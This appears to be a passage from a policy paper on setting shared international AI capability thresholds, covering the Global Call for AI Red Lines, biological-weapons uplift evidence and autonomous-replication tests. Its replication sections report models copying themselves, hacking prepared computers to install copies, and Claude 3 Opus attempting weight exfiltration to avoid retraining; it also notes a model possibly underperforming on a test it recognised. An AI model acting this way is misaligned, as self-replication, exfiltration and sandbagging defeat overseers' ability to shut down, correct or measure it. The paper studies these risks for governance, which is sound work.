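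For a first agreement, a duty to consult at a low ratio and a common floor at a high one would probably work best together. All five countries could sign both parts, which would spell out the test in full and set an expiry date for the numbers. Y and Z would see the same result as everyone else, and the other countries would have a specific decision to bargain over, though the package would not by itself make Y or Z restrict the model. Negotiators could then add market access or reciprocal promises for the range between the two ratios, where the countries disagree.

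A vague red line makes sense mainly as a first step towards a more precise agreement. It can put a danger on the diplomatic agenda before anyone knows how to test for it. The risk is that governments will treat the red line as the final agreement.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to start with a broad text is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. It launched on September 22, 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and urges governments to agree on operational and enforced red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and leading researchers from the United States and China.

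The Call does not endorse any specific red line, but its examples include bans on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" and on deploying AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction. The organizers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which countries can agree.

In an online debate after the launch, a critic objected that almost none of the examples identified a line. The critic argued that a red line should be a recognizable point that triggers drastic action, but existing models had arguably already crossed the one on weapons of mass destruction. The critic invented three bad policies in the same form, including a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population. The critic also worried that signatories had very different policies in mind, which would lead to confusion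 and conflict later.

The organizers replied that the Call was a first step and that the best red lines would be chosen later. They conceded that the examples had gray areas, but argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still useful. Nuclear regulators could have set their limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe ten times higher or lower, but having a limit is what matters. The treaty would not need to contain the technical definitions, because an expert body could write and update them.

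The idea of an expert body is sound and close to Kaplow's distinction between how detailed a law is and when someone supplies the detail. The nuclear comparison is less convincing because a national regulator can impose an arbitrary number on the companies it supervises, whereas countries have to consent to a treaty. Among the five countries, the choice between 2 and 4 determines whether Y and Z sign. The critic's worry about signatures also fits the vague clause in the model, which every country signs without changing what it does.

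Supporters of the Call accept that its red lines will have to become precise. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an OECD guest post that does not represent the organization's official view, argues that officials must define a red line exactly enough to test whether a system will cross it. It proposes starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behavior, then using case studies to narrow the gray area between them. The post gives "power-seeking" as a hard case, since an AI system might gather more computing power simply to finish a harmless task for its user.

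Case studies can narrow a gray area caused by unclear wording, but they may not help when countries differ in how much risk they will accept. All five countries in the model consider a ratio below 1.5 acceptable and a ratio above 4 unacceptable. They disagree about the ratios in between, even though they all understand the test.

The campaign has made some progress on wording. Its cyber example now specifies, among other things, end-to-end autonomous attacks on "hardened critical infrastructure targets." That is much easier to recognize than the original version, though it still has no test or score. The organizers report that participants at six workshops in five countries kept naming the same six areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This suggests some agreement about which harms matter, but people who attend workshops on red lines are more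 likely than most to favor them.

The organizers' plan for 2026 is also more modest than the Call itself. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says the year could end with a UN resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or with a ministerial statement launching treaty talks. Either would leave the tests, values and enforcement for later.

Individuals and organizations signed the Call, so the signatures are little evidence of which governments would accept even the vague version. One signatory, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, later made a proposal for common limits that is far more exact about measurement than the Call is.

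## Applying the method to help with biological weapons

Help with biological weapons is a good first subject for a shared AI capability threshold. Governments with very different regulatory cultures already treat biological weapons as a security problem, and the leading AI companies have written thresholds for them in similar words. But no existing test can reliably show when a model has crossed such a threshold, so negotiators who agreed on a number today would have little evidence for it.

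Anthropic and OpenAI each describe two tiers. The lower one covers models that help people with little training make known weapons, and the upper one covers models that help develop new and more dangerous ones. Google DeepMind has a single tier, which resembles the other companies' lower one.

### How much harm counts

California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for much larger events, such as threats to human survival, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. The policy's upper tier concerns weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, more than 100,000 times California's threshold.

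Suppose a model could help someone carry out an attack that kills 200 people, but nothing larger. The attack would meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, yet the model could remain below a company threshold written with pandemics in mind. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed floor has this gap because they based it on the companies' scenarios. Anthropic uses different definitions for different purposes. In a June 2026 policy proposal, it recommended that lawmakers define catastrophic risk in line with California's law (Anthropic, 2026).

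An agreement could use both levels of harm. Evidence that a model helps with attacks above the statutory level could oblige its developer to notify governments, while evidence that it helps with a pandemic-scale attack could trigger restrictions.

### Similar wording at the lower tier

The table compares the lower tiers. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries come from the policy versions that Anterola and colleagues examined. Anthropic has since revised its policy but kept this tier.

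| Company and version | Who gets help | What the help leads to | Compared with | Company's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated | Has treated leading models as over the line since May 2025 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novices" | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as over the line |
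| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | Judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the line in November 2025 |

Anterola and colleagues consider these tiers close enough to harmonize in principle, but the differences could still affect whether a model is judged to cross a threshold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording might cover a wealthy group with no scientific training, while Google DeepMind's might not, because it refers to resources instead of skill. A model that helped novices make a weapon too weak to kill many people could cross OpenAI's threshold but not the other two.

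The comparison year matters too. If novices succeed at a task 10 percent of the time with the tools of 2021, 20 percent with those of 2025, and 30 percent with a new model, the model's uplift ratio is 3 compared with 2021 and 1.5 compared with 2025. A floor of 2 would cover the model only in a country that uses 2021 for the comparison.

Even the company that wrote a threshold may be unable to apply it. In the system card released with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic called it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the lower tier. It had said something similar in April. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its threshold, but treated the model as if it did, as a precaution. If Anthropic can't be sure whether its own models meet its own definition, two governments that copied the definition into law could easily disagree about the same model.

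Vague risk thresholds are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

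### Upper tiers that differ

There is much less to harmonize at the upper tier. OpenAI's upper tier covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole process without human help. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI had not turned this definition into a test in its published evaluations, and Google DeepMind had no equivalent.

Anthropic changed its upper tier in May 2026, according to its version log. The tier had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. In April, the company had conceded that many models already met this definition if it was read literally, and that the wording did not match the risks it had in mind. The tier now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could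 do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The revision raised the ability required but lowered the level of harm required, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it.

The change may have affected Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5. In the system card, the company judged that a version without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers but did not cross the upper threshold. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the same position on its models generally in its August risk report.

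Anthropic had announced that it would probably revise the wording before it released Mythos 5, so the change may have been an honest correction. But if a treaty had simply referred to Anthropic's upper tier, the company would have changed the treaty's meaning without any government's consent.

### What the trials measured

In its uplift trials, Anthropic scored the written protocols that participants produced with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2 in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

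Anterola and colleagues warn that these figures came from small samples and had no confidence intervals. In a hypothetical trial, ten people with the model average 59 points and ten without it average 30, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. The ratio is 1.97, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from either 1.82 or 2. To show that the true ratio was below 2, Anthropic would need more than 4,000 people in each group.

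Opus 4.6 might also have underperformed because it recognized the trial as a test. Its lower score is therefore weak evidence that the danger had fallen.

RAND, an American research organization, published an earlier trial in 2024. Some teams planned an attack using only the internet, and others could also use a language model. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how viable their plans were. The models were much weaker than today's, and the study tested planning, not practical work.

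Two studies published in 2026 tested novices, and their results seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts' scores were available for four of the sets, and on three of these, novices with a model did better than experts without one.

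The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a physical laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of those with models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Only about nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the completion rate. For a typical single task, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

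The most likely explanation is that models helped novices far more with knowledge than with practical work. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Countries that relied on the trial would be basing a rule for 2027 on models from two years earlier.

### What expert panels add

Anthropic's assessment of the upper tier depends heavily on experts who try to use a model for harmful purposes and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means the model gave rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. Two of the three chemistry experts compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median score was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

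Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired biologists with people skilled in using language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

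This result suggests that a model can replace some expertise. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the upper tier because it lacked original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

An outside review on LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the verdict but criticized the evidence. The reviewers noted that the panels may have included fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities. They also estimated that people had two to ten times as many resources as the model on a computer-based design task. A larger budget might have raised the model's score.

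The next model, Mythos 5.2, performed better. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce its teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model remained below the upper tier but asked what higher number would have put it over. Without that number, a government can learn that a model improved but cannot predict how the developer will respond.

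### Why a large gain may change little

A biological attack requires success at several steps in a row. Anterola and colleagues describe six. Some depend mainly on information, while others depend on practical skill, materials or getting past checks by companies and governments. If any required step fails, so does the attack. For a chain of four steps:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each *p* is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have succeeded. The numbers in the table are invented. The first two steps require knowledge and the last two require practical skill.

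| Situation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.16% |
| Perfect help with knowledge | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Some help with one practical step | 80% | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0.32% |
| Some help with both practical steps | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.64% |

Perfect help with the knowledge steps raises the overall chance of success by a factor of about 1.6, because those steps were already likely to succeed. Raising the chance of success at one practical step from 5 to 10 percent doubles the overall chance.

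This argument is less reassuring when applied to people who know very little. If they had a 20 percent chance of success at each knowledge step, their overall chance would be 0.01 percent. Perfect help with knowledge would raise it to 0.25 percent, 25 times as high. The absolute chance would still be small, but many more people have little training than have a lot. A threshold based on a ratio therefore needs to specify whose success it measures.

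The simple formula also leaves out alternatives. If an attacker can complete a step in any of three independent ways, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14 percent

Evaluators who counted only one of those ways would underestimate the step almost threefold. Practical steps may also become easier as AI systems learn to guide laboratory work and control equipment, so a country could not rely indefinitely on a finding that those steps are hard.

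### The missing indicator

To be useful for the lower tier, a test must be one on which models don't already score near the maximum, or it can't register further progress. People outside the company that built the test must have checked it, and it should cover the whole chain. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that meets all these requirements. The table shows four of the candidates they considered.

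| Test | Can still register progress | Validated beyond one company | Covers the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam with images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | Yes | No |
| Computer-based biological design task | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's expert uplift trials | Yes | No | Nearly |

The best models scored about 52 percent on the virology exam when Anterola and colleagues wrote, compared with about 22 percent for experts. If countries set the threshold at the experts' level, leading models would already exceed it, including some that gave little measurable help with the whole chain of steps. The uplift trials come closest to measuring the danger, but other laboratories cannot repeat them.

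Anterola and colleagues therefore published only a specification for a future floor. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each step and give a range for each estimate. A computer would then draw values from those ranges thousands of times and each time calculate the chance of completing every step. The floor would apply if the increase in that chance exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. The help would also have to be concentrated in the steps that now hold attackers back.

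Using the 90th percentile makes the rule cautious. Suppose the experts' middle estimate is that a model multiplies the chance by 1.3, but they are so unsure that a tenth of the simulations give more than 2.2. The floor would apply. If better evidence lowered that 2.2 to 1.7, the floor would not apply, even if the middle estimate stayed at 1.3. This gives developers a reason to produce better evidence, but a panel could also trigger the floor just by being less certain.

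Nobody has yet produced the estimates for the hardest steps, so no country could apply this floor today. The floor addresses only the lower tier, and the upper tier would need a separate trigger.

### Acting without a verdict

Anthropic and OpenAI did not wait for a better test before adding safeguards to models that they could not show had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Its newest models come in two versions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

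Such caution also keeps students and medical researchers from getting useful answers. A country with a large biotechnology industry may therefore object to the safeguards even if it agrees about the danger.

An agreement would also have to require checks that safeguards are running. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read those that other checks had not explained. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low. If a treaty had required Anthropic only to state that safeguards existed, it could have done so in good faith throughout those eleven months.

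### Secret tests and missing records

Countries can't simply exchange their biological tests. Publishing one would spoil it, as it does other AI tests, and might also teach an attacker something. Sharing one privately with another government is also risky, because several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, according to a US intelligence assessment cited by Anthropic. A government that suspected a treaty partner of having such a program would not hand over its most realistic tasks.

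Harmless tasks offer a partial solution. The crop exercise, for example, tested whether a model could replace specialists, but it did not involve designing a weapon. Several countries could see the whole of such a test and run it the same way. Each could then privately compare the results with those of its secret tests. If the same models did well on both, the countries could use the public test as a shared indicator, and if not, they would know they needed a different one.

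There have been almost no biological attacks, so evaluators cannot check any test against a record of them. They can compare their estimates for cyberattacks with incident reports, but for sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the resulting harm are all unknown. Experts can make careful estimates, but they cannot show that their past estimates were right, as forecasters in other fields can.

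Reports of misuse help only a little in estimating the risk of a biological attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the report as the industry's first known admission of this kind. But five cases from one company can't show how many people attempt an attack, let alone how often a model makes the difference.

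As with aflatoxin, governments could accept the same estimates and still want different limits. Suppose ten groups attempt an attack each year, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.16 to 0.25 percent. On average, one attack would succeed about every 40 years instead of every 62. One government might find that intolerable. Another might accept it in return for faster medical research, and a third might doubt that as many as ten groups would try each year.

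### What governments could agree on now

Governments could start by defining the lower tier more precisely than the companies do. They would specify how much training, money and time the attacker has, which single year to use for comparison, and whether the threshold for harm is 50 deaths or much higher. They would need to negotiate these choices, but could make them without new science.

Countries could also agree to presume that any model scoring above experts on a validated knowledge test may be over the threshold, unless its developer shows otherwise. This would cover most leading models, including some that are not dangerous, so the consequences would have to be modest. The developer would notify the participating governments, describe its safeguards and report any serious failure in them. Countries that disagree about restrictions could probably accept this, much as they accepted the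 chemical hazard classes.

For every uplift trial, the developer would also report the details that any shared AI test needs, plus the confidence interval, the number of participants, how much training they had and which tools the comparison group used. None of this reveals the content of a dangerous task.

Downloadable models need an additional rule, because their developers can't restore safeguards that users have removed. Governments could require a developer to share its test results with them before it releases the weights of a model covered by the presumption. Some governments might then block the release, but the agreement would not have to require this.

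Governments could not yet defend a ban that applied automatically at an uplift ratio of 2, because developers could not measure the ratio precisely enough and, in some cases, a doubling would leave the chance of an attack very small. Governments also could not harmonize the upper tier, because the companies describe different abilities and have not said which results would trigger it. Mutual recognition of verdicts would be premature while they depend on a few experts chosen by the developer.

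Anthropic won't commit to its industry-wide recommendations by itself, but its policy includes some commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence. A useful first project would be a joint study in which experts from several countries estimate the hardest steps for the same model, without seeing one another's answers. If their ranges largely overlapped, governments could begin to negotiate a value for the floor. Ranges that were far apart would show that it was too early to set a precise number.

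## Applying the method to autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running there without human help. A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own machines, but if copies are running on other people's computers, someone has to find and remove every one. Governments broadly agree on the danger of biological weapons but lack a good test for it. Researchers have run several tests of replication since 2024, but whether they find that a model "can replicate" depends largely on which test they chose.

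### Four abilities under one name

The word "replication" can refer to at least four abilities:

- starting a second working copy on a computer the system can already use
- getting hold of new computers, by paying for them or breaking into them
- staying in operation when people try to remove the copies
- doing any of this without an instruction to do so

Definitions of autonomous replication differ in what they require. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues say a system replicates if it creates a separate, running copy with the same functions on a device it can already access. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report based on the Shanghai framework with yellow and red lines, requires a copy on other machines, made without human supervision. *The Closing Window*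 (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the broadest definition of the three, describing systems that can acquire computing resources, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down.

None of these definitions requires the system to act on its own initiative. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) treat that as a question of propensity (whether a system tries), separate from capability (whether it succeeds if it tries).

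### The Fudan studies and RepliBench

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two downloadable models had crossed a red line by replicating themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The researchers told each model to replicate itself on the local device and gave it ten attempts. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded five times and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B nine times. Neither model refused. In one failed attempt, the system shut down its own model to resolve a possible conflict between programs.

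The same group published a larger study in March 2025. It covered 32 systems, again with ten attempts each, and 11 systems succeeded at least once. The smallest of those 11 had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Larger models generally did better, with success rates rising from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion.

OpenAI and Google had recently tested stronger models and reported a low risk of replication. A weaker model is unlikely to have a dangerous ability that a stronger one lacks, so differences between the tests probably explain the conflicting results. The Fudan researchers used their own software to connect the models to a computer, and they tested the whole copying task instead of separate skills. They also gave the models access to the computer that would hold the copy.

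RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers more of what replication would require. Its 20 groups of tasks fall into four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing them on new computers, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows strong results on obtaining computing power but more mixed results on other tasks.

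Those scores counted a task as solved if the model completed it at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt has about an even chance of meeting that standard. RepliBench also tested the skills separately. As with the steps of a biological attack, a system that does fairly well at each skill could still rarely complete them all.

The second Fudan study and RepliBench hardly contradict each other. By early 2025, some models could copy themselves to a computer they had access to, but nobody had shown a model sustaining itself against realistic obstacles. A government would have declared the threshold crossed under the first definition but not under the broadest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, however, treats the two results as conflicting.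 It rates the second Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Under its scoring rules, such a pair gets an overall verdict of "speculative."

### What models could do in 2026

These results are now out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the success rate on its simplified replication tasks rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research organization Palisade reported the first test in which models had to break into another computer before installing a working copy there.

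| Model | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (downloadable) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen model tie in the first column but not in the second. If two countries set a threshold at 20 percent and only one counted refusals as failures, they would disagree about whether GPT-5.4 crosses it. Leaving out refusals makes sense for a downloadable model, because users can remove its safety training, but refusals are part of the protection for a model available only through its developer.

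The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Under the Fudan definition, which requires a copy with the same functions, even Opus 4.6's 81 percent would not count as self-replication. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three copies on computers in different countries in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

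The target computers each had a deliberate weakness and no active defenses, and the researchers told the models which computer to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable computers with powerful enough chips. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says self-replication is infeasible for now for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos because of the resources needed to run it.

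Smaller models would face less of an obstacle. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the downloadable model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests, which left out some security steps, but that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it.

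The warning started another argument about definitions. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication. That objection to the term is reasonable, but a model that can spread parts of its operation across strangers' devices could still be hard to remove. A definition that required a complete copy on every device might therefore leave out something governments care about.

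There is less evidence that models replicate unprompted. The UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Other researchers have provoked attempts by giving models a reason to make them. In one experiment that Air and colleagues describe, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 percent. A propensity test therefore has to specify the situation as carefully as a capability test specifies the task.

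### When copies would spread

Replication has one natural dividing line that help with biological weapons lacks. A population of copies grows if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it:

successors per copy = attempts per day × chance that an attempt succeeds × days before removal

Suppose each copy of an AI system tries to replicate once a day and defenders need ten days to remove it. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, a copy leaves 0.5 successors on average and the population dies out. At 33 percent, a copy leaves 3.3 successors and the population grows, but if defenders remove each copy in two days, the average falls to about 0.7.

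A limit of one successor is easier to justify than a success rate of 20 or 50 percent, but no laboratory can measure it from the model alone. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33 percent of the time against a computer that researchers had prepared for it, and nobody knows its success rate against ordinary computers. The number of successors also depends on how quickly defenders work, so the same model could spread in one country and die out in another.

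Even a system above that line might do little damage. *The Closing Window* points out that some systems could spread widely yet be far from able to cause large-scale harm. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether the harm is the spread itself or what the copies might do. They don't face this choice with biological weapons, where everyone agrees that the harm is death and disease.

### Support in China and the West

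In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement in Beijing that proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. Whether the Fudan systems crossed this line is debatable, because they worked without help but on a person's instructions.

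The idea has since appeared in several Chinese documents. The November 2026 report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh lists self-replication among catastrophic risks, and cites both the Beijing statement and the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to the report, the third version of China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, dated September 2026, has a dedicated framework for the risks of AI agents. The technical report based on the Shanghai framework tests whether agents replicate when an automated process keeps shutting down their services. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication, but it has not published the results.

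The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of its four risks, and replication is one of the abilities that could contribute to it. But developers set their own tiers, so one might treat a system's ability to copy itself to an accessible computer as a warning sign, while another might not see one until a system can pay for its own servers.

Air and colleagues trace how two leading American companies have, by contrast, reduced the role of autonomous replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's first policy made it a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6. OpenAI moved replication to a research category in 2025, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

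There is a reasonable case for not having a separate replication threshold. A model that can copy itself but do little else may be mostly a nuisance, and one capable enough to cause a disaster would probably cross some other threshold too. The case is weaker for downloadable models, which can keep spreading after their developers lose control of them. A replication threshold in Anthropic's policy would not have covered Qwen3.6-27B, but one in an international agreement could.

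### The threshold for automated AI research

The companies do still have thresholds for automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building better models. This is closer to the "improve" half of the Beijing statement than to the "copy" half. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording:

| Company and version | How much faster progress must be | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double the normal rate, observed or expected | Two years' progress in one year |
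| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times the 2024 rate | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Not stated |

The first two thresholds are similar because both give a company an extra year of progress. At double speed, it makes 24 months of normal progress in 12 months, and at five times normal speed, it makes 15 months of progress in three. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This is based on OpenAI's version, which takes a more capable model to trigger.

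They measure progress with a broad capability index:

rate of progress = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between their releases

The threshold applies if this rate is at least five times the company's earlier trend and the two releases are at least three months apart. The trend has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024, because steady acceleration would otherwise keep raising the baseline and the ratio might never reach five.

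Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, about four and a half months after Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times Anthropic's earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, which Anterola and colleagues estimate from two older models. This ratio is below the threshold, which Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross. But Anthropic still made roughly a year's progress, at its earlier rate, in those four and a half months.

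The main weakness of this threshold is that it applies only after the acceleration has happened. By then, the developer already has the faster-built model and can use it to build the next one. A company could also delay outside measurement by using a new model internally for months before releasing it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is retrospective, but they see this as a reason for every company to accept it as a floor. That may be true, but the same delay gives governments little time to act.

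Anthropic's own wording could apply earlier because it includes progress the company expects, but outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Another option is to track the inputs to research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share gives earlier warning but is a poor trigger by itself, because a large change in who writes the code may not change the speed of progress as much.

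Faster progress might come from a larger computing budget rather than automated research. To check for this, Anterola and colleagues suggest comparing the trend in computing power. They also argue that very fast progress deserves extra safeguards whatever its cause, because it leaves defenders less time to prepare for new models.

An agreement would need separate thresholds for AI research and autonomous replication. A company could speed up its AI research fivefold with models that never leave its computers, while a small downloadable model could spread without contributing to AI research.

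### What a joint test would have to fix

Countries could share replication tests more easily than biological ones. An attacker would learn little from a test that copies a harmless model between isolated computers, so testers in different countries could see the whole task and repeat it. They would have to share less about any part that involves breaking into computers. The wording also has support in both China and the West. But the biological thresholds at least describe a recognizable attacker and harm, while people who support a line against replication may mean any of the four abilities.

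A joint protocol would therefore have to settle more than the budgets and numbers of attempts that any shared AI test needs:

- Whether the system must copy its own weights, or whether installing another capable model counts.
- What the testers provide at the start, such as passwords, money or the address of a target.
- How well defended the target computers are, and what hardware they have.
- When a copy counts as working. It might only have to answer questions, or it might have to produce the next copy.
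- How long the copies must survive, and what the people trying to remove them may do.
- Whether testers ask for replication, give the system a goal that replication would serve, or do neither.
- How to count refusals, and failures in which the model seemed to suspect a test.

The second and fourth choices can greatly change the result. The Fudan systems succeeded with access to the target. In Palisade's tests, the larger Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19 percent of attempts, excluding refusals, but in only 6 percent when it also had to launch the next copy's attack itself.

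The protocol would also need rules for containment, because a model that escapes during a replication test causes the harm the test is meant to measure. The Fudan group began with two networked computers and then moved to a single isolated machine for safety. The Hugging Face incident showed that models can break out of test environments. Before any joint test, the participating laboratories should have outsiders check that the test computers cannot reach the internet.

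Governments could then report results in bands instead of arguing over a single definition. The lowest band would cover systems that can copy themselves to a computer they already have access to. The second would cover systems that can obtain new computers, and the highest would cover those that can also survive attempts to remove them. Testers would report separately whether a system did any of this unprompted. Some models reached the lowest band in 2024, so reaching it could justify little more than a duty to report results. A duty to consult before a developer releases a model's weights would fit better at the second band.

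The UK institute and the Fudan group could try this on one downloadable model, with the same instructions and the same starting access. If their success rates matched, that would suggest their 2025 results differed mainly because they had asked the models to do different things.

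## Adopting, enforcing and revising a shared threshold

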